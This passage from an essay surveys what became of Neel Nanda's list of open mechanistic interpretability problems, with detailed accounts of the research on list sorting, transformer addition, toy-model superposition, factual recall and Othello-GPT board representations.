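Prediction-market traders also misjudged where the work would happen. In a companion Manifold market, *In 2025, category distribution for solved problems*, they expected toy language models to make up 14% of solved problems, behind only circuits at 27% and algorithmic problems at 17%. The sheet ended with nothing recorded for toy language models, and algorithmic problems account for roughly a third of its total.

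### Claims with no recorded result

The first 98 rows of the sheet contain claims on 17 problems, seven of which also have recorded work. Kunvar's copy has 12 claims, three of them with recorded work. Kunvar made five of the 12 claims over three weeks in April and May 2023, all five on toy models of superposition.

People claimed 24 distinct problems, some of them in both documents. Sixteen have no recorded work beside the claim. For the other eight, the recorded work was often by someone other than the claimant. Kunvar claimed problem 4.1, which is to find out whether dropout makes a toy model align its features with individual neurons, but the recorded answer is a post by Lewis Smith. The claim on five-digit arithmetic came 18 months after the explanation of addition linked in its row.

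Claiming a problem took one comment, so the high proportion of claims without results is not surprising. One contributor, who claimed the question of why models have so many induction heads, added that he was "not investigating very deeply". Another planned to study how models close brackets as a project for an introductory AI safety course, and a third wanted to study circuits in Othello-GPT for a bachelor's thesis. A group working on a reinforcement learning problem opened a Discord channel for it. Any of these people may have finished without reporting back, but nobody had to close a claim, so the tracker does not show whether they finished or gave up.

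People went on signing up after July 2024, when Nanda stopped recommending the list. Of the 16 dated claims in the first 98 rows, five are later than that:

| Date | Problem |
|---|---|
| 24 August 2024 | 3.6, how a network permutes a list |
| 27 September 2024 | 4.4, what happens in a toy model when some features are much rarer than others |
| 1 January 2025 | 2.21, how Duplicate Token heads recognise a repeated name |
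| 14 April 2025 | 3.8, five-digit addition and subtraction |
| 15 May 2025 | 1.9, how attention-only models with three or four layers differ from those with two |

The May 2025 claim is the only entry among the 23 toy language model problems. These contributors may not have known that the list was out of date. Nanda put his notice on the sequence's introductory post, but the instructions at the top of the sheet don't include it and still describe the sheet as a way to find interesting problems. Someone who arrived by a direct link would have had no reason to doubt them. Or the contributors may have read the notice and not minded, since someone who wants practice on a small network can still get it after research has moved to other problems.

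### Published work that the tracker misses

The tracker depends on someone noticing that a published result matches a row and writing a comment. This often fails to happen, as several of the problems that extend the indirect object paper show. Problem 2.23 is to find out what the Name Mover heads, including the negative ones, do outside the indirect object task. McDougall and colleagues published a study of one of the Negative Name Movers in 2023, but the row is empty in both documents.

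Problem 2.24 is to find out when other heads compensate for a missing Name Mover, and whether dropout is the cause. It has no entry either, although McGrath and colleagues addressed the dropout question in 2023. Problem 2.20 is to look for a general pattern in backup behaviour. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* took this up in 2024, but the sheet has nothing in that row, and Kunvar's copy has only a claim from July 2023.

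None of these papers fully solves the problem it relates to. McDougall and colleagues, for example, say much more about one negative head than about Name Movers in general. But contributors to the sheet accepted partial answers to other problems, so by that standard all three papers should be listed too. The sheet records work on two of the 11 problems in this group, and adding these three problems would make five.

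Three misses in 11 rows suggest that the true number of problems with some relevant published work is well above 29. But it would be wrong to multiply the whole count by two and a half. The indirect object circuit is one of the best-known results in the field, so researchers have probably published more on these problems than on most.

Two rows in the tooling category look like further omissions. Problem 6.39 is to see whether GPT-3 can identify what the texts that most activate a neuron have in common, and OpenAI published work in May 2023 in which GPT-4 did much the same for neurons in a GPT-2 model. Problem 6.47 is to build on Arthur Conmy's attempts to find circuits automatically. Conmy and colleagues published a method for this in 2023, and others have since extended it. Kunvar's copy lists no work for either problem. A blank in the copy is weaker evidence than a blank in the sheet,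 because 18 of the sheet's first 98 rows have recorded work and the copy marks only half of those 18.

Other problems can be done without producing a write-up. Problem 9.1 is to explore random neurons in Neuroscope, and a beginner could learn from an afternoon of this but have no document to submit. Problem 6.48 is to resolve some of the open issues in TransformerLens, and that work would appear in the library's code rather than in a post. The learned features category has many exercises of this sort, so its blank column may mean that few people tried them, or that those who did saw no reason to write them up.

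### Entries that count for too much

In five of the 18 rows with recorded work, the entry marks the answer as incomplete or uncertain. The contributor to problem 3.4, on modular subtraction, believes the linked project is "a partial solution". For problem 3.11, on training one model on several arithmetic tasks, the sheet links to a paper that "may tackle" the question. An entry on Othello-GPT links to a post that addresses the problem only "conceptually". The row on continuing sequences such as "1 2 3 4" lists "related" and "preliminary" work, and the project on choosing the right pronoun has "preliminary" in its title.

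A sixth row, 2.37, has a different defect. The problem is to explain how a larger model adds two-digit numbers, but two of the row's three links lead to posts about a toy transformer that subtracts. The third is the October 2023 explanation of addition, which also fills the row for 3.8, on five-digit addition and subtraction. A single piece of work therefore accounts for two of the 18. It fits 3.8 much better than 2.37, though it covers only the addition part of 3.8.

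Excluding these six leaves 12 of the 98 rows, or about one in eight. Their entries include no such concession, but they aren't necessarily solutions. The list-sorting row contains only a link to a code repository, and the row on predicting the output of simple code contains only a link labelled "Code". A reader would have to open each link and judge whether the evidence supports an answer.

Some of the recorded work may also have been done independently of the list. Five of the 18 rows link to research papers, on sequence continuation, factual recall, graph problems, multiple arithmetic tasks and simple automata. The sheet does not record whether the researchers had seen Nanda's problems, and readers could submit other people's work, so a link is not evidence that they had. For example, researchers were already studying factual recall before Nanda listed it, and he advised readers to start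 from ROME, an earlier project that traced where a language model stores facts. A 2023 paper on factual recall could easily have appeared without his list.

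## Listed problems followed from claim to result

A link under "Existing Work" can mean that the list prompted the work, or that a reader later matched someone else's result to a listed question. Only the first case is evidence that the list led to research. The best way to tell is whether the researchers name the list as the source of their question.

### Sorting a list with one attention head

Problem 3.1, which Nanda rated A, is to train a small transformer to sort fixed-length lists, then work out how it does so. The format suggested in the tracker is a START marker, the unsorted numbers, a MID marker, then the same numbers sorted.

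The row links to the code for *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, a hackathon entry by Bagiński and Kolly, who gave their career stage as "Beginner". They trained a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP on lists without repeated numbers. In the abstract, which Bagiński posted under the username MatthewBaggins, they report that at each step of the sort, the network searches the unsorted list for numbers greater than the current one and gives most weight to the closest.

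Take the list 4 6 2 9. An attention head gives each number in the list a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 100%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a number *x* scores −(*x* − *c*) if it is greater than the current number *c*, and −10 if it isn't, and that the MID marker counts as zero. The weights are then:

| Current token | Weight on 4 | Weight on 6 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 9 | Number written next |
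|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MID | 11.7% | 1.6% | 86.6% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 4 | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 9 |

The head copies the numbers it attends to, so the one with the most attention weight gets the highest logit and the network writes it next. One head is enough because each step depends only on the last number written and the contents of the list. The network never has to compare two numbers in the unsorted list or count how many it has already written. The same rule would fail on a list with repeats, such as 4 6 4 9, because a head that attends only to greater numbers would go from the first 4 to 6 and skip the second 4.

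Bagiński and Kolly found this pattern clearest with one head, and found more complex algorithms when they added heads. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, later studied such a one-layer network with several heads. By the end of training, the heads had settled into two main arrangements. In the first, which they call vocabulary-splitting, the heads handle separate ranges of numbers. The second is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues' name for the behaviour of head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small. Vocabulary-splitting appeared with or without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that researchers often credit with pushing networks towards simple solutions. Nobody has added this paper to the row for 3.1.

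Three people rated the hackathon entry, and it placed third for mechanistic interpretability and twelfth for generality. One judge asked to see the work extended to large language models. The feedback fairly reflects the project, which gave a clear answer to a small question.

Bagiński and Kolly don't mention Nanda's list in their submission or abstract, but they probably took the question from it, since their title ends in almost exactly the words of problem 3.1, "Sorting fixed-length lists".

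### Adding numbers from left to right

Philip Quirke's October 2023 explanation of addition is listed beside problem 3.8 (rated B), on small networks that add and subtract five-digit numbers, and problem 2.37 (rated C), on how larger language models add.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) describes the work in full. Quirke and Barez describe themselves as machine learning researchers, and Barez had already published other research on AI safety, so the project is little evidence of what a complete beginner could do. They trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on sums such as 12345+67890=, using about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, too few for it to memorise the answers.

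People usually add from the right and carry as they go. A transformer has to write the leftmost digit of the answer first, before it has written any of the digits that might send a carry there. Quirke and Barez found that the network handles each answer digit separately, and looks at three pairs of digits to do it. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the heads divide the work as follows:

- One head adds the two digits in the same column and drops any carry.
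- Another looks one column to the right and detects whether that pair adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less than 9.
- The last looks two columns to the right and detects only whether that pair adds up to 10 or more.

A pair that adds up to exactly 9 produces no carry of its own, but passes on any carry that reaches it. The rule is therefore

answer digit = (sum of this column + *c*) mod 10

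Here *c* is 1 if the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, or if it adds up to 9 and the column after that adds up to 10 or more. Otherwise *c* is 0. The sum 13452 + 24563 = 38015 uses every part of it:

| Column | Sum of the column | One column to the right | Two columns to the right | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thousands | 1 + 2 = 3 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Thousands | 3 + 4 = 7 | 9, passes on a carry | 11, carries | 8 |
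| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9 | 11, carries | 5 | 0 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 = 11 | 5 | – | 1 |
| Units | 2 + 3 = 5 | – | – | 5 |

Quirke and Barez checked this account by using TransformerLens to ablate one head at a time, replacing the head's output with its average. On sums that need no carrying, ablating the head that adds the column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, so the typical probability on the right digit fell from about 95% to 2.5%. Ablating either of the other heads raised the loss only to 0.08. They also found that the network does all its useful computation at 6 of the 18 token positions and computes each digit one step before outputting it.

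Their account also predicted a failure. In 445 + 555 the columns add up to 9, 9 and 10, so the thousands digit depends on a carry that starts three columns to its right, but the heads attend only two columns across. The rule gives 0 for this sum instead of 1,000. Quirke and Barez tested sums of this kind and found high loss, even though they had added extra examples to the training data. This result is the strongest evidence in the paper because they predicted the failure from the mechanism before testing for it.

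The heads can send the MLP 60 combinations of results (10 × 3 × 2). Quirke and Barez suggested that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each, but did not test this. They also did not work out how the network calculates the first two digits of the answer, where the training loss was lower than the rule for the middle digits would explain. Quirke and Barez (2024) published the paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

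### What the later work on addition found

Quirke and Barez then worked on long carries with Clement Neo. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024; since revised), they trained 46 small networks, most with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test questions, whereas the earlier one-layer network had reached about 99% accuracy.

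In the algorithm they describe, each column gets one of three labels: 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U (uncertain) if it adds up to 9. The network combines the labels from left to right. It keeps its current label unless that label is U, in which case it takes the next one. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens columns are both U, and the units column, 5 + 8, is 1. Combining U with U leaves U, and combining that with 1 gives 1. The network can therefore determine that the answer starts with 1 before it outputs any digits. The same carry turns the two nines into zeros, and the units column leaves a 3, giving 1003.

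Quirke and colleagues searched all 27 accurate networks that handled addition for the parts this algorithm requires, and found every part in each network. The head that did each job varied between networks. In one five-digit network, they kept 48 of the 152 components they had mapped and replaced the rest with their average outputs. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random components instead. In a harsher test, they kept the original 48 and replaced the others with activations from different inputs, and the network retained 62%.

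Subtraction gave weaker results. Most networks trained only to subtract fell short of the accuracy target, so Quirke and colleagues studied subtraction mainly in networks that also added. In those networks, only about half of the accuracy remained under the same test on six-digit subtractions with a positive answer, and about 37% on those with a negative answer. They report that they traced this shortfall to gaps in their map of the network and eliminated it.

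The two papers describe the one-layer network's mistakes differently. Quirke and colleagues give 0901 as its answer to 555 + 446 (the correct answer is 1001), which is what it would write if it could not pass a carry through even a single 9. The 2023 rule does pass a carry through one 9 and would give 0001.

This research answers much of problem 3.8. It doesn't answer 2.37, because a network trained only to do arithmetic may not add the way a general language model does. Quirke and colleagues point to a 2025 analysis by Lindsey and colleagues of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that adds by combining lookup tables with an estimate of the answer's size.

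It is unclear whether the list prompted any of Quirke and Barez's 2023 paper. They thank the organiser of an interpretability hackathon and do not cite the list. They do cite an earlier study in which Nanda and Tom Lieberum argued that models contain separate circuits because each sub-task has its own training loss curve. Quirke and Barez say that nobody had examined those circuits and that they set out to do so. Nanda therefore clearly influenced the project, at least partly through his research.

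### Features of unequal rarity

Problem 4.4 is the clearest example of a listed problem leading to a result. It concerns the toy model that Anthropic researchers built to study superposition, which is trained to compress many features into a few dimensions and then recover them. In the original experiments, every feature was equally rare. The problem, rated B, is to find out what happens when some are much rarer than others.

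The problem was claimed on the tracker in September 2024, and the answer followed just under seven weeks later. In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) writes that the question came from Nanda's list. He had long been interested in interpretability but had not known how to enter the field, and he took on the project to become more comfortable with its problems. The write-up was his first post on the forum LessWrong.

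The model takes a vector *x* of features, compresses it to a shorter vector *h*, and tries to rebuild *x*:

*h* = *Wx*
*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction the model assigns to one feature, and *b* is a vector of constants. A feature's sparsity is the probability that it is zero in a given input. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance that the researcher sets for that feature.

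Jain gave the model five features and two hidden dimensions. He tried four scenarios: the most important features are the least sparse, the most important are the most sparse, sparsity is random, and all features are equally important but vary in sparsity. He ran each scenario eight times from different random starting weights. The model represented at most four features, and often only three, although it could represent all five when they were equally sparse.

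When the most important features were also the least sparse, they tended to get a dimension each, while the less important ones shared. When the most important features were the most sparse, every feature the model represented shared dimensions with others. This makes sense, because a common feature would interfere more often than a rare one with the features sharing its dimension.

Jain then tried a larger model, with 80 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and used the Frobenius norm of *W* to estimate how many features it represented. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each represented feature has a column of length about 1 and each missing feature a column of length about 0, the squared norm is roughly the number of features represented. The last column of the table gives the squared norm.

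| Scenario | Norm reported by Jain | Rough number of features, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sparsity | 7.55 | 57 |
| Most important features least sparse | 4.98 | 25 |
| Most important features most sparse | 6.60 | 44 |
| Random sparsity | 5.75 | 33 |
| Equal importance, varying sparsity | 6.43 | 41 |

Jain concluded that a model will most likely always represent more features when they are equally sparse. His evidence supports a narrower claim, because the comparison is fair only if the features were about as sparse on average in every scenario, and he does not report that they were. If they were denser on average in the uneven scenarios, that alone would reduce the number represented. Mixing features present in 1% of inputs with features present in 0.1% might well not reduce the number at all.

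Jain could not explain why the model completely ignored the least sparse features when all features were equally important. In the comments, one reader argued that representing common features leaves the least room for others. The arithmetic supports this. If features occur independently, one present in 90% of inputs appears alongside one present in 1% of inputs 0.9% of the time, which is 90 times as often as two features that are each present in 1%. Another reader, Jake Ward, suggested that the model might use the constants in *b* to predict the same value every time for a feature that is almost always present, and so need no direction for it.

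Jain replied to Ward that this might be one way to think about it, but that he still had no clear idea why the effect appeared only when features were equally important. The other scenarios may have hidden the effect, because the model would have kept the most common features despite the drawbacks when they were also the most important, and would have dropped them anyway when they were the least important. Nobody in the discussion tested any of these ideas.

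The post is a respectable first project, and it took about as long as Nanda had estimated for a B problem. Jain took his question from the list, but for many of his experiments he reused code from ARENA, a training course created by Callum McDougall.

### Factual recall

Problem 2.7, rated C, is to explain how a language model recalls facts, starting from ROME, an earlier project on where models store them. Nanda asked how much more specific a researcher could get, perhaps down to individual heads or neurons. The problem's row contains a bare link to a paper from April 2023, four months after the list began to appear.

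In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. For each model, they used about 1,200 queries that it completed correctly. A typical query is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model must complete with "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, and the remaining words express the relation.

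Geva and colleagues' main method was to stop the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, by setting those tokens' attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax so that their weights became zero. They did this for every head in a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), and moved the window through the network to see where it hurt the prediction. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to collect the relation from the other tokens first and the subject afterwards.

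The researchers then examined what the model had stored at the subject's last token. They converted the activations there into a ranking of words, took the top 50, and measured how many also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's starting vectors. By removing parts of the network, the researchers found that the early MLP layers added most of this information.

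Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps. The early MLP layers gather facts about the subject at its last token, the relation moves to the end of the sentence, and attention heads in the upper layers pick out the fact that fits the relation. They saw attention heads extract the answer in about 70% of predictions. This account is a substantial advance on knowing where facts are stored, but it covers only heads and whole MLP layers, and Nanda had also asked about neurons.

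None of this is evidence that newcomers took up problem 2.7. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, Google Research and Tel Aviv University, and Mor Geva had published on how MLP layers store information in 2021, before the list existed. They write in their introduction that earlier researchers had studied where models store facts but had written little about how models retrieve them. They credit the idea of knocking out connections to methods in genetics and to Wang and colleagues' circuit paper, which Nanda had also drawn on for his post on circuits. The problem and the researchers' answer are similar because both came out of the same recent research.

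### Papers beside three other problems

The same doubt applies to problems 3.10, 3.11 and 3.12, which are about graph theory, training one network on several arithmetic tasks, and automata (simple machines that move between states). In the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, the row for each of these problems links to a 2024 research paper but includes no contributor's name or statement that the list prompted the work. The hedged comment on 3.11 seems to be from someone who came across the paper, since its authors would have known whether it tackled the problem.

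Nanda also linked to examples of the graph problems he had in mind and asked whether the automata results would match "the theory", so other people were already working on both. Without a statement from the researchers, it is safer to treat all three papers as later matches. Excluding them and the factual recall paper would leave 14 of the 18 filled rows in the part of the sheet examined earlier.

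The row for problem 3.11 omits a better match, the work of Quirke and colleagues. The problem is whether a network trained on several tasks learns the same circuits as networks trained on each one, and whether it uses superposition. Quirke and colleagues trained nine networks from scratch on both addition and subtraction, and another 14 that started with the weights of an accurate addition network. In both groups they found individual components that worked on both operations. The networks that started from addition weights also reused the addition circuits, although their accuracy fell when the researchers repeatedly reset those weights to their original values during training.

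### Why beginners could finish these problems

The networks for sorting, addition and sparsity were all small enough to train quickly. Each of Quirke and Barez's experiments took a few minutes on a Colab processor, and most of the larger networks for addition and subtraction took under an hour on a single GPU. Jain could run every scenario eight times, and so distinguish real patterns from chance effects of the starting weights. A beginner who tried to repeat the factual recall experiments on a model with 6 billion parameters would have had far less room for mistakes.

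These problems also have a known ground truth. A few lines of code can give the right answer to any sorting or addition question, so researchers can generate unlimited training data and record the network's mistakes exactly. Jain chose his model's features himself and could see from the weights which ones were missing. Geva and colleagues had no exact record of what a language model knows about Iron Man, so they approximated it from Wikipedia.

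Knowing the right answers makes it easier to catch a wrong explanation of how a network reaches them, but it doesn't reveal the network's algorithm. Quirke and colleagues point out that for most tasks it is hard to tell whether a proposed circuit is real or only looks plausible.

The problems differ in how clearly they end. The sorting problem ends when someone finds a rule that reproduces the network's answers and matches its attention pattern. Addition seemed finished in 2023, but the network still failed on long carries, and that failure became the researchers' next question. The question "What happens when sparsity is uneven?" has no natural end. Jain stopped with one result unexplained, and could reasonably have stopped earlier or continued for months.

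A small network, known answers and a clear end do not guarantee that anyone will finish or even start a problem. Problem 3.7, on sequences in which each number depends on the previous two, has all three, but its row is empty. The row for problem 3.15, on five-digit multiplication, is also empty. In 2023, Quirke and Barez suggested approaching multiplication by putting a trained addition network inside a larger, untrained one. The larger network might then learn multiplication faster and be easier to interpret, because researchers would already understand part of it.

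## The Othello-GPT problems and their notebook

Problems 3.30 to 3.33 concern Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They came with more help than most problems on the tracker. A newcomer could start from a trained network, a recent result about it, a notebook of working code and several pages of advice. This makes them a good test of what difference starter code makes.

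### The claim that the network tracks the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change squares some distance away, so reconstructing a position from a list of moves requires calculation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They gave it neither a board nor the rules. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square a player can move to (the four centre squares are full from the start). On games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. They also trained a copy on games that left out one of the four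 possible opening moves, which removes a quarter of the game tree. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%, so memorised games could not explain the result.

The researchers then used probes to test whether the network represents the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations, and the best one got 20.4% of squares wrong. The best probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, probes with a hidden layer got at least 25.4% wrong, so their accuracy on the trained network depended on something it had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

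A probe with a hidden layer, however, might compute the board itself from simpler information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still includes this caution about the experiment. The best evidence against this explanation came from editing the activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them by gradient descent until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then let the network finish its run. If the changed board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move in the top *N* displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which makes 0.12 errors equal to about one illegal move per 17 boards. The edits worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach.

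### Reading the board as "mine" and "theirs"

The nonlinear result cast doubt on whether simple tools could explain networks, since direct logit attribution and similar methods assume that features are directions. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, published in March 2023, describes the 20 or so hours he spent looking for a simpler explanation. He later learned that Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had disagreed over the same question. Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation really was nonlinear.

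Nanda took one game and changed its latest move so that the square he labels C0 went from legal to illegal. He then patched activations between the two versions. Patching a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, recovered 75% of the effect on C0's logit. Among the 30 positions, out of 3,000, that activated this neuron most, some had white on D1 and black on E2, and others had the reverse. When he recoded the discs by whose turn it was, D1 always held the opponent's disc and E2 the player's own. A player who moves to C0 in such a position traps the disc on D1, so the neuron seems to detect one way C0 can be legal.

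If the network codes every square like this, a linear probe for black and white has to fail. Let *m* be 1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. A linear probe would need weights that make

*am* + *bt* + *c*

positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Adding the two black cases together gives 2*c* > 0, and adding the two white cases gives 2*c* < 0, which is impossible. A probe with a hidden layer can combine *m* and *t*, and Nanda suspects that Li's did.

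He had trained separate probes for black's and white's turns, using only the middle of each game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, did the experiment properly, with one probe for all moves at each layer. The table gives each probe type's best accuracy at any layer and what that accuracy means on a 64-square board.

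| Method | Accuracy | Squares wrong per board |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the likeliest state of each square at that move | 61.8% | 24 |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 75.0% | 16 |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98.7% | 0.8 |
| Linear probe, mine/theirs/empty | 99.6% | 0.3 |

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the linear results against a stricter baseline, a probe that knows who placed a disc on each square but ignores all later changes of colour. This baseline reached 76.2% for black and white, slightly above the 74.5% of the probe on the network's activations. The old linear probes had therefore found nothing beyond where the discs were first placed. With "mine" and "theirs", the baseline reached 80.3% and the network's probe 98.6%. As a share of the possible improvement, that is

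(0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) ≈ 0.93

The remaining gap can only close by working out which discs have changed colour, so this is good evidence that the network does so.

The new coding also made the board easier to edit. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer, without gradient descent. On a benchmark of 1,000 cases, this averaged 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for Li's method and 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction averaged 0.02. Nanda had tried a cruder version on a few games that weekend, found it needed adjusting from case to case, and called it the weakest part of his investigation.

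### The projects and the code

Nanda used the rest of his write-up to describe what he hoped other people would do. The tracker's rows follow his headings, so they presumably joined the list after its first publication. Problem 3.30, rated A, is simply to try one of his starter projects. The other three rows, rated B–C, are his broader directions:

- **3.31, modular circuits:** find the parts of the network that compute the board and the parts that use it to choose moves, and study each separately.
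- **3.32, neurons and superposition:** work out what the MLP neurons do, and whether features share them.
- **3.33, a "laboratory":** use the network to test general conjectures about transformers, such as whether they clear old information out of the residual stream.

Problem 3.31 depends on treating the probe as a checkpoint in the middle of the network. The residual stream is a sum, so a probe's reading splits into one contribution per component, much as a logit does:

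*p* · *x* = Σ*c* *p* · (output of component *c*)

Here *p* is the direction for a feature such as "the disc on D1 is mine", and *x* is the residual stream. A researcher can see which heads and neurons write that information, then look for neurons that read it, which have input weights pointing in the same direction. Earlier circuit work, including the indirect object circuit, had to trace everything from the input tokens to the output.

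Problem 3.30 has six starter projects. Two are to work out how the network decides that a square is or isn't blank. Another is to follow a centre square that changes colour many times and guess what each layer does to it. Two more are to start from the probe's "mine" or "blank" direction for one square and look for neurons that read it. The last is to find the direction that records whether white is about to move, and to check whether it shares its dimension with anything else. Nanda had not tried any of them. He expected them to be easy, though he also expected at least one to go badly wrong, and he told readers to move on if they got stuck.

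He also listed the steps he had skipped, as tasks for anyone who wanted to build on the work. These included training a single probe on all moves, running Li's benchmark on his edits, and retraining the network without dropout.

The notebook contained most of Nanda's tools and demonstrated activation patching and how to use the probe to read neurons. The tools handled several tedious tasks that each newcomer would otherwise have to do, such as converting between the network's numbering of the playable squares from 1 to 60, the board code's numbering of all 64 squares from 0, and labels like "C0" that people can read. Drawing boards and debugging animated plots had taken him about four hours, a fifth of the time he spent on the project. Li and colleagues had already published the network's weights, the games and their own code, and Nanda wrote that he could not have done the work without them.

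He also reported a mistake of his own, which is probably as useful to a beginner as the code. Several neurons in layer 4 seemed to specialise in detecting when a particular square was blank. This was odd, because the network can compute this much earlier from the list of moves alone. The probe's "blank" direction overlapped with the direction that raises the logit for moving to the same square, since only blank squares are legal moves. The neurons were even better aligned with the logit direction, so he had probably mistaken neurons that promote a move for neurons that detect a blank.

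### Who finished what

The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* lists no work on problems 3.30, 3.32 or 3.33, and only a conceptual post for 3.31. Kunvar's copy lists no work on any of the four. Much more work on these problems has been published than either spreadsheet lists.

Andrew Lee of the University of Michigan ran all the experiments in his paper with Nanda and Wattenberg. He trained the better probe, ran the benchmark, and answered most of the starter question about blank squares. Each token names a square, and a square never becomes empty again after a move there. Attention heads in the first layer pass the moves to later positions, and their output for a move points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction for that square (an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 would be exactly opposite). A probe distinguished empty squares from full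 ones 76.8% of the time before those heads and 98.9% of the time after them.

The harder question is how the network computes whose disc is on each square. A program could update the board after every move, but an eight-layer transformer cannot perform up to 60 updates in sequence. Nanda and colleagues found two partial clues. Some heads attend only to the player's own earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. The network also has a linear representation of which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted that direction for one flipped disc, the average error of the network's predictions against the resulting board was 0.49, compared with 1.69 without the edit. The direction therefore affects the predictions, though editing it works less well than editing the network's representation of the board.

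They also found that the simplest account, in which the network works out the board and then chooses moves from it, was incomplete. From about move 30 onwards, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. This remained true when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that determine which moves are legal. Editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions, giving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. They suggested that the network has several circuits, including a shortcut for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves.

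*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) cites Nanda's write-up and intervenes on the linear representation one layer at a time. It reports that the representation affects the next move at certain layers, and that the network develops and uses it about halfway through its layers.

The biggest revision came from trainees whom Nanda supervised in the summer of 2024 in MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers. They split the probe's readings into contributions from each component, the method he had suggested for 3.31, and found that parts of the network frequently strengthen and weaken the board representation during a run. Their interim conclusion was that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. An invented example is "if the player has just moved to B4, and C4 was the opponent's and D4 the player's, then C4 is now the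 player's". Their best guess was that the whole algorithm is a collection of such rules, although they could not rule out a single neat algorithm alongside them. The network still represents the board accurately, but it probably doesn't compute it the way an ordinary Othello program would.

Problem 3.31 may also have produced a student thesis. Jim Maar made the only claim on it, in May 2024, for his bachelor's degree. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites a 2025 work by a Maar, among others, for the view that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict moves. This is probably the same person, since the surname and subject match. Neither tracker records a result for the problem.

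The same paper uses decision trees to describe neurons, the subject of problem 3.32. It checks the trees against probes for the board and for flipped discs, the two representations that Nanda and colleagues had described, and adds a probe for the square just played. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from a weakness in the earlier probes, which treat every combination of square and colour as a separate direction even though squares and colours are distinct concepts. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) uses linear probes and sparse autoencoders on the same network to detect rule violations.

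Other researchers tested the finding on different networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies new probing methods to several language models, some already trained on ordinary text. In *othello gpt 0* (2025), a blogger trained a network with about 6 million parameters on a 6×6 board. It predicted legal moves 99.97% of the time, and linear probes again recovered the board. This is the closest example here to a newcomer's project in the spirit of 3.30, although it repeated earlier work rather than answering one of Nanda's six questions.

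### What the code changed

Papers from 2023, 2025 and 2026 all study the network that Li and colleagues trained, because its weights were published. Each could therefore start from the probes and results of the one before. Shared weights let researchers test a guess about a network without rebuilding it first, though they do not ensure that anyone will do so.

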